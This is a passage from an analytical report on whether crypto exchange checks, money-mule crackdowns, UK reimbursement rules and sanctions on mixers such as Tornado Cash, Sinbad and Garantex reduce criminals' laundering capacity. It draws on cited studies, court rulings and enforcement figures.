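The figures cover different years, and some of Huione's $408 million may have been lawful, so the table gives only an idea of scale. But Binance's 0.007 percent amounts to at least three times Huione's payments.

Dividing by trading volume also makes the criminal share look smaller than dividing by deposits would. Suppose customers deposit $1,000, of which $1 comes from crime, and then trade the whole sum 20 times. That $1 is 0.1 percent of deposits but only 0.005 percent of trading volume. An exchange's percentage can therefore fall because its honest customers trade more, even if it stops no criminal money.

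Crime's share can also fall across the whole market while the amount grows. In TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, it fell from 1.3 percent of the blockchain volume that the firm could attribute in 2024 to 1.2 percent in 2025, even though the amount reached a record. Binance's measure gives some indication of how typical its customers are. Judging whether exchanges limit cash-out requires comparing the money they accept from criminals with the money criminals have to launder.

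### A wall, a filter or a fee

BlockSec's 80 percent figure and the million dollars a day from Huione show that identity checks did not keep scam money out of the largest exchanges, at least in 2025.

The checks do catch some money. FATF describes how Indian exchanges reported unusual deposits connected to scam compounds, which led to enforcement action. OKX froze accounts that had received most of the money stolen from Carrissa Weber, a Canadian who lost more than $25,000 to a fake job. But it did so in October 2025, about two months after ICIJ had sent it the addresses, and by then the scammers had had months to withdraw the money.

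The checks also make laundering more expensive. Criminals who no longer send coins directly to an exchange have to manage extra wallets or pay someone else to do it. According to Chainalysis, as reported by Asia Times, scammers turned to Chinese-language laundering networks as they used exchanges less, "potentially because exchanges can freeze funds." If that is the reason, part of these networks' fees is for avoiding the checks. In the model, filters and fees both raise k.

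Checks could also reduce capacity (C) if exchanges closed suspicious accounts quickly. The account in Myanmar moved about $222,000 a month, eleven times the $20,000 assumed earlier for a bank mule. A gang with $4 million a month to launder would need 18 accounts like it, compared with 200 bank accounts. The gang would have to replace two a month if each account lasted nine months, but about 78 a month if the exchange closed each one after a week. Whether it could find that many depends on how many people will lend or sell their names, and on whether AI-made identities can take their place.

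To close accounts that fast, an exchange has to pay more staff and give up those customers' fees. Griffin told ICIJ that this gives exchanges an incentive to let the activity continue. Fines give them a reason to stop it, and ICIJ counted at least $5.8 billion in penalties and settlements against exchanges worldwide. In the United States, that pressure eased in 2025. The Justice Department said it would no longer pursue platforms for their customers' crimes, although it continued its case against OKX, and President Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao.

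### Whether one lax country undoes the rest

Customers can easily move to another country's exchange. In 2022 India introduced a tax on cryptocurrency income and a 1 percent levy on transfers, and FATF reports that a significant share of trading then moved to unregistered exchanges abroad. Those customers were mostly avoiding a tax, and criminals who risk losing everything to a freeze have a stronger reason to move.

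Governments have limited means of following criminals to foreign exchanges. Only about a third of the countries with licensing rules told the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) that they apply those rules both to local exchanges and to foreign ones that serve their residents. Getting information from abroad is also slow. When German police traced about €800,000 in a drug case to a foreign exchange, the company referred them to one country and then another. The police received the coins about four months after a court ordered the seizure.

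A lax exchange still has to give its customers money they can spend, and it often depends on stricter firms to do so. In the Indian case, the launderers moved scam proceeds through lightly regulated exchanges abroad, then sent the coins to registered exchanges in India to withdraw rupees to local bank accounts. The Indian exchanges noticed the launderers at that stage, so using the foreign exchanges had only delayed the check.

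Small exchanges may also need a larger one to trade with. Many hold accounts at a bigger exchange and pass their customers' orders through it, which is known as nesting. Nesting can be lawful, but Estonia's financial intelligence unit found an unlicensed foreign firm that had opened accounts at a licensed exchange by posing as private customers. Suex and Garantex, which the US later sanctioned, both nested within Binance. Good controls at a large exchange can therefore cut off many lax ones, whose customers could otherwise all trade through it.

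Countries with lax rules can also tighten them. The company behind OKX is based in Seychelles, and from 2017 to November 2022 it let people trade without proving who they were. Seychelles has since adopted the travel rule, and FATF rated the country largely compliant in 2026.

A single weak spot can defeat identity checks only if criminals can get ordinary money there without also going through a stricter firm. ICIJ found cash desks and couriers that anonymously exchange large sums of cryptocurrency for banknotes, including some in London and Toronto. Britain and Canada both have the travel rule and FATF's second-highest rating, so a launderer may not have to leave a well-regulated country to avoid its exchanges. ICIJ did not estimate how much money these services can handle, so it is unclear whether they could replace the large exchanges or only serve the criminals those exchanges turn away.

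## Whether money mules are scarce

How much a gang can launder through money mules depends on how quickly it replaces the accounts that banks close. Suppose a gang acquires R accounts a month and passes an amount v through each before someone closes it. Its monthly capacity is then

C = R × v

If banks halve the amount each mule can launder by closing accounts sooner, a gang has to recruit twice as many mules to launder the same total. The supply of mules limits that total only if the gang can't recruit enough extra mules, however much it pays.

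### How mule networks find and use accounts

A mule network needs recruiters, who find account holders, and controllers, who decide which account receives a payment and where the money goes next. A fraud gang can do this work itself or pay others to do it. *Money mules as a service* (Robertson) describes specialist groups that recruit, verify and manage mules in several countries for other criminals. In April 2025, Romanian, French and British authorities broke up a group that had recruited hundreds of mules, according to Eurojust (2025), the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. The group made at least €3 million, mainly from fake business emails.

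Some account holders knowingly sell their accounts. The Star's *Four arrested, S$440,000 seized after Singapore operation against money mule activities* (2024) describes suspects aged 18 to 22 who allegedly handed over newly opened bank accounts, mostly on Telegram, for up to S$500 each. Patnaik's *Many Youngsters Willingly Becoming Mule Account Holders for Fraudsters* (2026) reports that some young people in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh sell their accounts directly to cybercriminals, without a recruiter.

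Other account holders think they have found a job or business opportunity, or that a buyer has overpaid them for something they sold online. Some never agree to move money. South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service (2026) warned people selling gold online that the payment they receive may come from a scam victim. The scammer leaves with the gold, and the bank freezes the seller's account. The regulator had received only 34 such complaints in four months, but a gang that works this way doesn't have to recruit anyone.

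Most mule accounts seem to belong to real people and to have existed for some time. NoCash's *Money mules are getting older*, which draws on data from Lloyds Bank, says that criminals rarely open them with fake identity documents. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a study that Lloyds funded, found that about 60 percent of the bank's known mule accounts were more than a year old and about 20 percent were more than five years old. In Thailand, 30 percent of the mule accounts that banks closed between March 2023 and April 2024 were recently opened, according to The Nation. A long-held account has a history of ordinary payments, which makes a few criminal ones harder to notice, so a forger would have to fake that history as well as an identity.

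### What limits each account

Banks can limit how much an account sends, watch it for unusual payments, and close it. Thailand plans to cut the daily limit for account holders aged 12 to 18 to 10,000 baht (about $300) after finding more than 6,500 mule accounts in that age group, according to Thairath Online's *Crackdown on Mule Accounts* (2026). South Korea instead caps new flexible savings accounts at three per person per quarter at each institution, unless the customer visits a branch, according to Herald Business' *Limits set amid surge in secondhand-market scams*.

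Monitoring works only if the bank acts quickly. Westmore and Owen studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28 percent of the money entering the accounts left within 15 minutes, another 25 percent left within the hour, and less than 15 percent was still there after a day. A bank that waits for the victim to complain will usually find the account almost empty. Closing the account at that point stops the gang from reusing it but doesn't recover much of the first payment.

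Closing a mule account also makes the holder's identity useless for opening others, but only if other firms find out. Thai cryptocurrency businesses must turn away applicants whose names are on the country's lists of mule account holders, according to *Thailand*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. In Singapore, people involved in mule offenses may face restrictions on banking and phone lines, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police investigate 255 scammers and money mules in islandwide enforcement operation* (2026). Japan's Financial Services Agency warns that anyone who sells an account may be unable to open another.

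British firms share less information about mules. One small payment company told the consultancy Frontier Economics that the people it blocks open accounts elsewhere: "It's endless." Without a shared blacklist, a recruiter can take the same person to the next firm instead of finding a new person for every closed account.

### What the case counts measure

Cifas, a nonprofit that runs the UK's National Fraud Database, recorded more than 34,000 cases of suspected mule activity in 2024, 8 percent fewer than in 2023, according to Robertson. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports a further 17 percent drop in the first half of 2025. But Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 cases in the first half of 2026, up 69 percent from a year earlier.

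Much of that increase probably comes from a change in how banks report cases. Cifas introduced a category for money mules during 2025, and its members filed over 22,000 cases under it that year, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the 2026 rise to this category and to better detection. A 69 percent increase to 13,000 implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. If the annual figure counts the same kind of case, members filed more than 14,000 in the second half, so the number fell slightly in early 2026. The 34,000 cases in 2024 must use a broader definition.

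The fall in 2024 is no better evidence that mules were disappearing. UK consumers lost £460 million in 2023 to authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a payment. Losses in 2024 were still over £450 million. Banks recorded 8 percent fewer mules that year, but almost as much money was stolen, so either each mule moved more or banks recorded a smaller share of them. The drop in early 2025 is more likely to be partly real, because APP fraud was also falling by then. However, Neopay reports that analysts cautioned that the drop in recorded mules did not reflect a fall in activity.

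The figures from Europol's annual operations have the same weakness, since they count what police and banks found during a few months of each year. They come from European Banking Federation (2021) and the federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests | Mules per recruiter |
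|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 57 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 39 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 23 |

The number of mules identified halved in 2022 while arrests rose by more than a third, which suggests that police priorities changed rather than the supply of mules. Recruiters look like a better target than mules because there are dozens of known mules for each known recruiter. But recruiters may not be hard to replace, since anyone who can post a job advertisement can try recruiting.

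Asian authorities report much larger numbers. In the first three months of 2025, Thailand closed 135,279 mule accounts and arrested 869 people over such accounts and fraudulent SIM cards, according to Bangkok Post's *130k mule accounts closed*. It closed about 45,000 accounts a month, three times the average rate in 2023 and early 2024. India's cybercrime center has identified about 2.7 million mule accounts, according to the news agency ANI's *India mule accounts surge in fraud schemes* (2026). In Japan, police cases over traded bank accounts rose from 2,539 in 2020 to 4,321 in 2024.

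Criminals have found enormous numbers of account holders, but authorities have also removed enormous numbers, so it is hard to tell from these totals whether gangs have as many as they want.

### How much one mule can carry

Dividing the money stolen by the number of known mules gives a rough idea of how many mules a gang needs. The Singapore figures come from DollarsAndSense's *Could Your Child Or Elderly Parents Accidentally Become A Money Mule?*. The Thai row is calculated as if the 63 billion baht in fraud losses The Nation reports for 27 months accumulated at a steady rate.

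| Cases | Money involved | Known mules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK APP fraud, 2023 | £460 million | About 37,000 suspected cases | £12,400 |
| Singapore police operation, July 2026 | About S$18 million | 579 suspects, including some scammers | S$31,000 |
| Thai financial fraud, March 2023 to April 2024 | About 33 billion baht | About 200,000 accounts | 163,000 baht, or about $4,600 |
| Romanian group, 2025 | At least €3 million | Hundreds of people | €10,000 if there were 300 |

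The averages would be lower if police and banks had found every mule, and higher if they counted money again each time it passed through another account. The amount each mule moves also varies widely. Stomp's *24 arrested over scam-related money mule activities* describes 24 people in Singapore linked to S$3.1 million in losses, or about S$129,000 each. This amount is presumably high because police charge the busiest mules first.

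Still, the averages all fall between about $5,000 and $25,000, not far from the slightly under $10,000 that Krebs reported for bank fraud about fifteen years ago. Faster payments and online recruitment have not obviously let each mule move much more money. This supports the argument for a ceiling, because a gang that steals ten times as much from bank customers needs close to ten times as many mules.

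### What accounts cost

If gangs were competing for too few accounts, they should be willing to pay a large share of what an account can carry. The S$500 that some young Singaporeans accepted is only 1.6 percent of the S$31,000 average, though a gang that buys through a recruiter will pay more than the holder receives. Free Press Journal's *Cyber Fraud* reports prices closer to what fraudsters pay, which police obtained in Indore, India. Suspects there sold savings accounts for 15,000 to 20,000 rupees and current accounts, which Indian businesses use for frequent payments, for 100,000 to 150,000. Both need a person's name, so the much higher price of a current account suggests that buyers are paying mainly for the amount it can carry.

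The clearest sign that mules are scarce is a rise in the price of their bank cards in Russia. *Dropper cards have risen in price to forty thousand rubles* (PlusWorld, 2025) quotes Bogdan Shablya, head of financial monitoring at Russia's central bank, as saying that a card's price rose from 5,000–6,000 rubles to 30,000–40,000 during 2024. Shablya attributed the rise to closer cooperation between the central bank and Russia's banks, which had learned to block cards quickly. Mule networks had to replace hundreds or thousands of accounts a day.

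In the formula, v fell and the networks had to raise R. If there had been unlimited willing mules at the old price, the networks could have bought more cards without paying six times as much for each. But they did get more cards, so the higher price seems to have brought in more sellers or persuaded existing ones to take more risk. New criminal penalties can't easily account for the price increase, because Russia didn't make it a crime to hand over a bank card for gain until June 2025, according to a local government notice from Neya, in the Kostroma region.

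The effect on a gang's income depends on how much money passes through each card before the bank blocks it. If that were a hypothetical 500,000 rubles, a card bought for 5,500 rubles would cost the gang 1.1 percent of the sum. If faster blocking halved the amount to 250,000 and the card's price rose to 35,000, the cost would be 14 percent. Profits would fall noticeably, but the gang would still keep 86 percent of the money and have good reason to continue. Shablya's figures are one official's estimate, and a central bank has an interest in showing that its policy works.

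Prices would be better evidence of scarcity if we also knew how long criminals can use each account. The Thai banks found that most mule accounts made five or more transactions after receiving victims' money, but a controller can make five transfers in minutes. The Lloyds data cover how long money stays in an account but don't show how long criminals can use the account.

### Making the receiving bank pay

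A bank that hosts a mule account used to lose little when stolen money passed through it. Since October 7, 2024, UK rules have required banks and payment firms to reimburse most consumers who fall for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. A policy that makes firms look for mules should reduce fraud if mules are hard to replace. Otherwise, the money should go through other accounts.

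The UK's payments regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess the results. Frontier compared the first year of the rule with April to December 2023, before firms began preparing for it, and adjusted for the usual summer peak in scams. It found that the value of APP fraud fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year. The monthly number of scam payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700, and rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of low-value scams.

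Frontier did not count mule accounts, but the fraud each firm received is a reasonable substitute. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much APP fraud, relative to their total payments, as the best. The five worst then cut their rates by between 52 and 94 percent. Among the five best, some firms' rates fell by up to 23 percent and others' did not fall. If mules had moved from the worst firms to the best, the best firms' rates should have risen.

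Some of the improvement may be chance, because firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to do better in the next, whatever the rules. But a 25-fold gap is too large to be mainly luck, and firms told Frontier that the threat of having to pay had led them to invest in controls. The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier had no unaffected firms for comparison and could not say how much of the fall the rule caused.

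Some of the fraud probably moved abroad. Losses to APP fraud paid into foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Even if the rule caused all of this increase, the increase would offset only a little over half of the £73 million reduction. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million. But they were already growing before the rule, and Frontier's main estimate already includes many of them.

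Launderers also adjusted within the UK. Finextra's *Savings accounts see huge surge in mule linked activity* cites Synectics, which sells fraud detection, as finding that mule activity spread from current accounts to savings accounts. Firms reported fewer new measures against the later accounts in a chain than against the account that receives the victim's payment. The rule gives firms less incentive to act against those later accounts, because a firm becomes liable for receiving money from the victim, not from another mule. Receiving firms returned only 16 percent of the value of claims.

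However, firms reimbursed £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The average for the previous three quarters was £59 million. Some of these claims will concern scams from months earlier, so the increase does not prove that fraud is rising again.

### Checking names and slowing payments

The UK had already introduced a check that compares the payee name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. This targets fraud like the Portland case, in which the victim means to pay a real contractor but has someone else's bank details. The check makes a mule account less useful for that kind of fraud without removing the mule.

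The largest UK banking groups had used the check since 2020, covering about 90 percent of payments, so Frontier Economics expected most of its effect to have come before the 2023 baseline, but did not estimate that effect separately. Consumers still lost £485 million to APP fraud in 2022, although they might have lost more without the check.

Launderers benefit most from speed, which payment delays reduce. Since October 30, 2024, UK law has let firms hold an outgoing payment for longer when they suspect fraud. The law took effect three weeks after the reimbursement rule, and Frontier could not separate their effects. Eight of the 23 firms that described their controls had introduced or changed payment delays, and six of those had never joined an earlier voluntary reimbursement scheme. Those six seem to have done so because they became liable for reimbursement. One such firm combined holds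 on risky payments with new monitoring and warnings, and its losses were about 50 percent below its forecast.

Thailand has gone further without solving the problem. Since January 31, 2025, it has barred financial institutions from processing payments to or from suspected mule accounts (The Nation, *Bank of Thailand gets tougher on mule accounts with new rules*, 2025). A year later, *'Mule' accounts proliferate* (Ngamkham, 2026) still described mule accounts as pervasive and reported that police were considering delaying high-risk transfers.

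Stricter account freezing also hurts innocent people. Thai shopkeepers and other citizens have lost access to their money after unknowingly receiving stolen funds, according to The Pattaya News (2025). Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that fear of freezes led people to withdraw unusual amounts of cash. The risk that honest customers will stop trusting their accounts limits how far banks can reduce v.

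### How quickly recruiters can replace mules

People who doubt that mules are scarce argue that hardship and social media keep producing new ones. Britain's National Crime Agency, which Westmore and Owen quote, thinks cost-of-living pressure will continue to draw a wider range of people into the work. That judgment is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many more people become mules when unemployment rises.

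The evidence on online recruitment is stronger. In an Irish banking industry survey, almost half of young adults said someone had approached them about using their account to transfer money, and a significant share said they would consider it (The Irish Times, *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months*, 2026). Fewer would probably hand over an account than say they would consider it, but recruiters are clearly reaching many people.

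Recruiters may also change countries. According to ANI's summary of a 2026 report by BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, criminals targeting Indian consumers moved from overseas mule accounts to Indian ones as authorities cracked down on scam centers in Southeast Asia. In Thailand, recruiters have enlisted teenagers, possibly because adults are becoming harder to find. The 6,500 accounts in that age group equal only about 5 percent of the accounts that Thailand closed in a single quarter, so recruiters still seem to find most of their mules in other age groups.

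Bank fraud could increase greatly with a plausible number of mules. If each mule launders £12,400 through one account, laundering ten times what UK consumers lost to APP fraud in 2023 would take about 370,000 mules a year, or roughly 0.7 percent of the country's 55 million or so adults. Recruiters could hardly find that many within weeks, and those who tried would probably have to pay more, as the Russian networks did. The number looks attainable over several years, especially while someone blocked by one British firm can still open an account at another.

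## Whether sanctions on mixers and laundering markets remove capacity or move it

A money mule moves perhaps a few thousand dollars before a bank closes the account, whereas a mixer, exchange or guarantee market can handle hundreds of millions. Closing one of these services could remove much more laundering capacity than closing a mule's account, unless its customers go elsewhere, which is known as displacement.

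If a closed service passed an amount V each month, and other services take up a share d of its business, the capacity lost is

V × (1 − d)

If V is $50 million a month and rivals take up 80 percent of it, criminals lose $10 million of monthly capacity. The loss usually shrinks as rivals expand. Even when rivals take up all of V (d = 1), criminals can be worse off, because the new service may charge more, take longer or hide money less well. In the model, higher fees and more frequent seizures raise k but do not change C.

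### What sanctions can reach

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of sanctioned people and organizations. Americans may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party. Foreign banks that knowingly provide significant services to a listed party can lose their accounts at US banks.

These penalties matter to people and companies with something to lose in the United States. An exchange can refuse coins from a listed address, and a hosting company can take down a listed website. But someone laundering stolen money is already committing a serious crime, so one more prohibition adds little deterrence. Sanctions on a laundering service therefore work mostly through the law-abiding firms and customers around it.

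On August 8, 2022, OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer made of software. The sanctions covered the mixer's website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which nobody could alter or switch off. OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer since 2019.

### Why a mixer needs other users

A Tornado Cash user pays a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool and receives a secret code. Whoever has the code can withdraw the same amount to a different address. The ledger shows both payments but no link between them. Hiding the link depends on "a critical mass of users," as Willett (2024) explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the appeals court opinion that went against the sanctions.

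Let D be the number of deposits a thief makes in a pool and H the number that other people make. As with a coinjoin, an observer's chance of picking out one of the thief's coins is the thief's share of the pool, D / (D + H). To keep that chance no higher than p, the thief can make at most

D = H × p / (1 − p)

deposits. If p is 10 percent, each of the thief's deposits needs nine from other people. A mixer's capacity for criminal money is therefore proportional to how much everyone else uses it, and it shrinks when they leave, even if the code runs as well as before.

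Tornado Cash is too small to hide very large thefts. The holders of the Binance money moved 488,000 ether in mid-November 2026, which would have made 4,880 deposits of 100 ether each. For those to be only one in ten of all deposits, other people would have had to make 43,920 deposits of the same size, worth about $7.7 billion at the time. Global Ledger found that Tornado Cash received $2.05 billion on Ethereum in all of 2025.

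### What the 2022 sanctions changed

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared use of Tornado Cash before and after the sanctions, with data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After the sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
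| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

Use and the number of new addresses making deposits both stayed low until the end of the study. The main website had gone offline, and some exchanges had begun blocking transactions that involved the listed addresses.

The amount of ether in the pools recovered better. Many users withdrew their money when OFAC announced the sanctions, but deposits then built up again. The pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether eventually held more on average than before the sanctions, but the 100-ether pool, which held most of the money, did not. Weekly traffic in the 100-ether pool was down by an average of 16,300 ether, or about $20 million at mid-2022 prices.

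The sanctions therefore affected people with large sums the most. Someone with a few ether could still hide it among many deposits in a pool, although fewer people may have made those deposits. The capacity to hide large sums stayed reduced for at least 16 months, longer than most of the pharmacies in the spam trade went without a bank.

Shorter comparisons can overstate the effect. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reports that Tornado Cash's inflows were 68 percent lower in the 30 days after the sanctions. But a single theft, from the Harmony blockchain's bridge, had supplied 65.7 percent of the stolen money it received in roughly the two months before. Stolen inflows would have dropped sharply once those thieves finished, even without sanctions. Brownworth and colleagues' averages cover several years, so a single theft distorts them less.

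The people who maintain the Ethereum ledger could also have refused to process the mixer's transactions. Transactions are added to the ledger in batches called blocks, most of which are assembled by specialized firms called builders. Twelve builders assembled about 79 percent of the blocks in the study. As a group, they did not exclude the mixer, and the share of blocks that included its transactions generally rose after the sanctions. Earlier research that Brownworth and colleagues cite found delays of only seconds for such transactions.

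Some large block builders began to leave out Tornado Cash transactions in August 2023, after a district court ruled for the Treasury. From then on, two builders produced more than half of the blocks that included these transactions. The two were not a chokepoint, because any builder willing to take the transactions could have replaced them. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions also earned lower fees, so the builders who accepted them do not seem to have done it for the money.

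### Honest users and thieves

Nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to laundering, according to figures cited by Willett. Some people use mixers to protect their privacy. Tyler Almeida, one of the six users who sued the Treasury, had donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale, another of the six, started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his home address.

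Honest users had the most reason to obey the sanctions. OFAC offered licenses to people who wanted to retrieve money from Tornado Cash's pools, but a thief didn't need one, because the contracts paid out to anyone with a valid code. The sanctions made Tornado Cash less useful to thieves largely by driving honest people away. Harm to honest users was therefore part of how the sanctions worked, and is hard to defend as a minor side effect.

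If honest users left Tornado Cash and criminals stayed, the criminal share of its money should have risen. Global Ledger traced about $655 million, or 32 percent, of the mixer's 2025 inflows to high-risk sources such as hacks and scams. The share reported for 2022 was a quarter, but that figure covers all mixers and uses a different definition, so the comparison is weak.

Many honest users may have found another way to keep their payments private. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* describes a move to mixers designed to comply with the law, and to secondary networks that process transactions off Ethereum's main ledger. By 2025 those networks accounted for nearly half of mixer activity. Some privacy services now refuse deposits from known criminal addresses. If the screening works, honest users can have privacy without their deposits helping to conceal stolen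 funds, and the older mixers lose capacity as those users leave, even without sanctions.

### The court ruling and the delisting

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that OFAC had exceeded its authority. The law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Judge Willett wrote for the court that property must be something a person can own. The developers had permanently given up control of the pool contracts in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, so nobody could own the contracts or keep anyone else from using them.

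The Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash ruling is narrow. According to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, the court did not decide whether OFAC could list Tornado Cash as an organization. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many groups behind decentralized services keep some control over them, in which case the court's reasoning would seem not to apply. The ruling does not protect exchanges or ordinary mixers, because their operators hold customers' coins.

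The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, according to its *Notice* (2025) to the district court. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration "remains deeply concerned" about North Korean hacking and laundering, as Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025) reports. Roman Semenov, one of the mixer's developers, remained on the list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025).

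US prosecutors charged Semenov and a second developer, Roman Storm, with money laundering and sanctions offenses in August 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Convicting a developer can discourage others from building new mixers, but it cannot reduce the capacity of contracts that already run without him.

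### What happened after the delisting

If the sanctions had been limiting capacity, use of Tornado Cash should have risen once they ended. Among thefts in which hackers used a mixer, Tornado Cash's share rose from 42.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 74.3 percent in the second, according to Global Ledger. The first half includes more than three months after the sanctions ended, so the difference between the periods with and without sanctions may be larger.

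The total amount of stolen money going through mixers did not rise with Tornado Cash's volume. Hackers put about $339 million through mixers and similar privacy services in the first half of the year and about $311 million in the second. Tornado Cash seems to have taken business mainly from other mixers, which suggests that they had been absorbing much of what the sanctions pushed out.

Moving money from Tornado Cash to an exchange became easier after the mixer's delisting. In 2025, exchanges directly received $278,000 from Tornado Cash before the delisting, or 0.16 percent of withdrawals, and $66.7 million afterwards, or 4.74 percent. These figures imply that total withdrawals rose from about $2.2 million to $4.9 million a day, though changes in the price of ether could explain part of the increase. The exchange figures also include money from honest users, who no longer had to avoid the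 exchanges' sanctions filters.

Hackers took an average of 8 days to get the last of their stolen money to a mixer or exchange in the first half of the year and 10.6 days in the second, a slowdown Global Ledger attributes to victims reporting thefts sooner. The sanctions had made direct deposits at exchanges harder, but lifting them had no visible effect on the total that thieves mixed or on how long laundering took.

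### Mixers with an operator

A conventional mixer has an operator who takes in customers' coins and pays out different ones. Police can stop the service completely by arresting the operator and seizing the servers. The lasting effect on laundering capacity depends on how soon another mixer replaces it.

| Service | What happened | Replacement | Longest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | Stopped in April 2022; US sanctions followed in May | Sinbad, probably run by the same people | About ten months |
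| ChipMixer | Shut down by German and US authorities in March 2023 | No single successor | Unclear |
| Sinbad | US sanctions and server seizures in November 2023 | YoMix | 79 days |
| Three main coinjoin coordinators | Shut down after law enforcement action in June 2024 | Many independent coordinators | Unclear |

The gaps are upper limits because they end when a tracing firm's findings about the replacement became public, and criminals had started using it before then. Blender closed before OFAC sanctioned it, so the sanctions can't have stopped it unless its operator expected them.

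Elliptic linked Blender to the new mixer Sinbad because a wallet it believed Blender's operator controlled sent bitcoin to Sinbad before it officially opened, according to CoinDesk (2023). CryptoSlate's *Blender coin mixer may have rebranded* puts the suspected operator's early transfers to Sinbad at $22 million. An operator who can supply that much bitcoin gives a new mixer's first customers other funds to mix with theirs, which makes up for the shortage of users that would otherwise hold the service back.

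Sinbad became the second-largest mixer by volume in 2023, according to Proskauer's *Don’t Get Caught Up in the Mix*. Fortune (2023) reports that OFAC linked it to drug trafficking and sanctions evasion. Cryptonews' *YoMix Replaces Sanctioned Sinbad Mixer for Lazarus Hacker Group* (2024) reports that after authorities seized Sinbad's servers in the Netherlands and Finland, Chainalysis found that a North Korean wallet that used to receive money from Sinbad was receiving it from YoMix.

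Sinbad ran for at least nine and a half months before it closed. Even if the hackers then had no mixer for the full 79 days, they had one for nearly 80 percent of the combined period. They probably had one for more of it, because other mixers were open throughout. One wallet's move is not enough to show how much of Sinbad's volume YoMix took over, so d remains unknown in this case.

Coinjoins are harder to shut down for good because the coordinator, who arranges the joint payments, never needs to hold customers' coins. *CoinJoin ecosystem insights for Wasabi 1.x, Wasabi 2.x and Whirlpool* (Svenda, Gavenda and colleagues, 2026) reports a "proliferation of new independent coordinators" after the three main ones closed. When users are spread over many small coordinators, each has fewer others to hide among in a joint payment, so capacity for large sums could have fallen even as the number of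 services grew. But coinjoins still took in some $342 million from the Binance theft in November 2026, so substantial capacity remained even if some was lost.

Starting a mixer does not seem difficult. *Unmixing the Mix* (Tippe and Deckers, 2025) surveyed cryptocurrency forums and found 20 active mixers, none of which asked customers to register or identify themselves. But a new mixer has few users, and therefore little liquidity, and no reputation for not stealing deposits. Soon after the Tornado Cash sanctions, Lenfield of Chainalysis said that without liquidity "you effectively dry up a lot of" a mixer's capability (FXStreet, *Tornado Cash left a void, time will tell what fills it*, 2022).

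Tornado Cash's large crowd of users had been hard for other mixers to match. In the first half of 2022 it received 74.6 percent of the funds stolen on Ethereum, according to a count by the security firm SlowMist that FXStreet cites. Seizing small mixers one by one would remove less laundering capacity, because each has fewer users to hide stolen funds among.

Criminal cases against operators may discourage replacements more than sanctions do. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The court accepted the forensic evidence connecting him to the service, which should worry anyone hoping to run a mixer anonymously from a country that cooperates with the United States.

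### Garantex and Grinex

The Russian exchange Garantex kept its customers after the US sanctioned it in April 2022. Most of them were in Russia, which does not enforce US sanctions, and Blockworks reports that Chainalysis concluded they had "virtually no incentive to stop using Garantex." Sanctions that rely on customers obeying the law can do little in countries where the law lets them keep using the exchange.

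In March 2025, US, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's websites and servers, and Tether froze stablecoins the exchange held. US prosecutors said Garantex had processed at least $96 billion in cryptocurrency since April 2019, an average of about $1.4 billion a month. Customers then moved to a successor, Grinex. When the Treasury sanctioned Grinex that August, it said the exchange had already handled billions of dollars.

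At its average pace, Garantex would have handled about $7 billion in five months. The figure of "billions" for Grinex is too vague to tell whether it replaced a third of that business or all of it, but the replacement took months at most. Even an exact turnover figure would not measure laundering capacity, because much of the trade was lawful under Russian law. The owners of the frozen stablecoins bore the lasting loss.

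### Huione and the other guarantee markets

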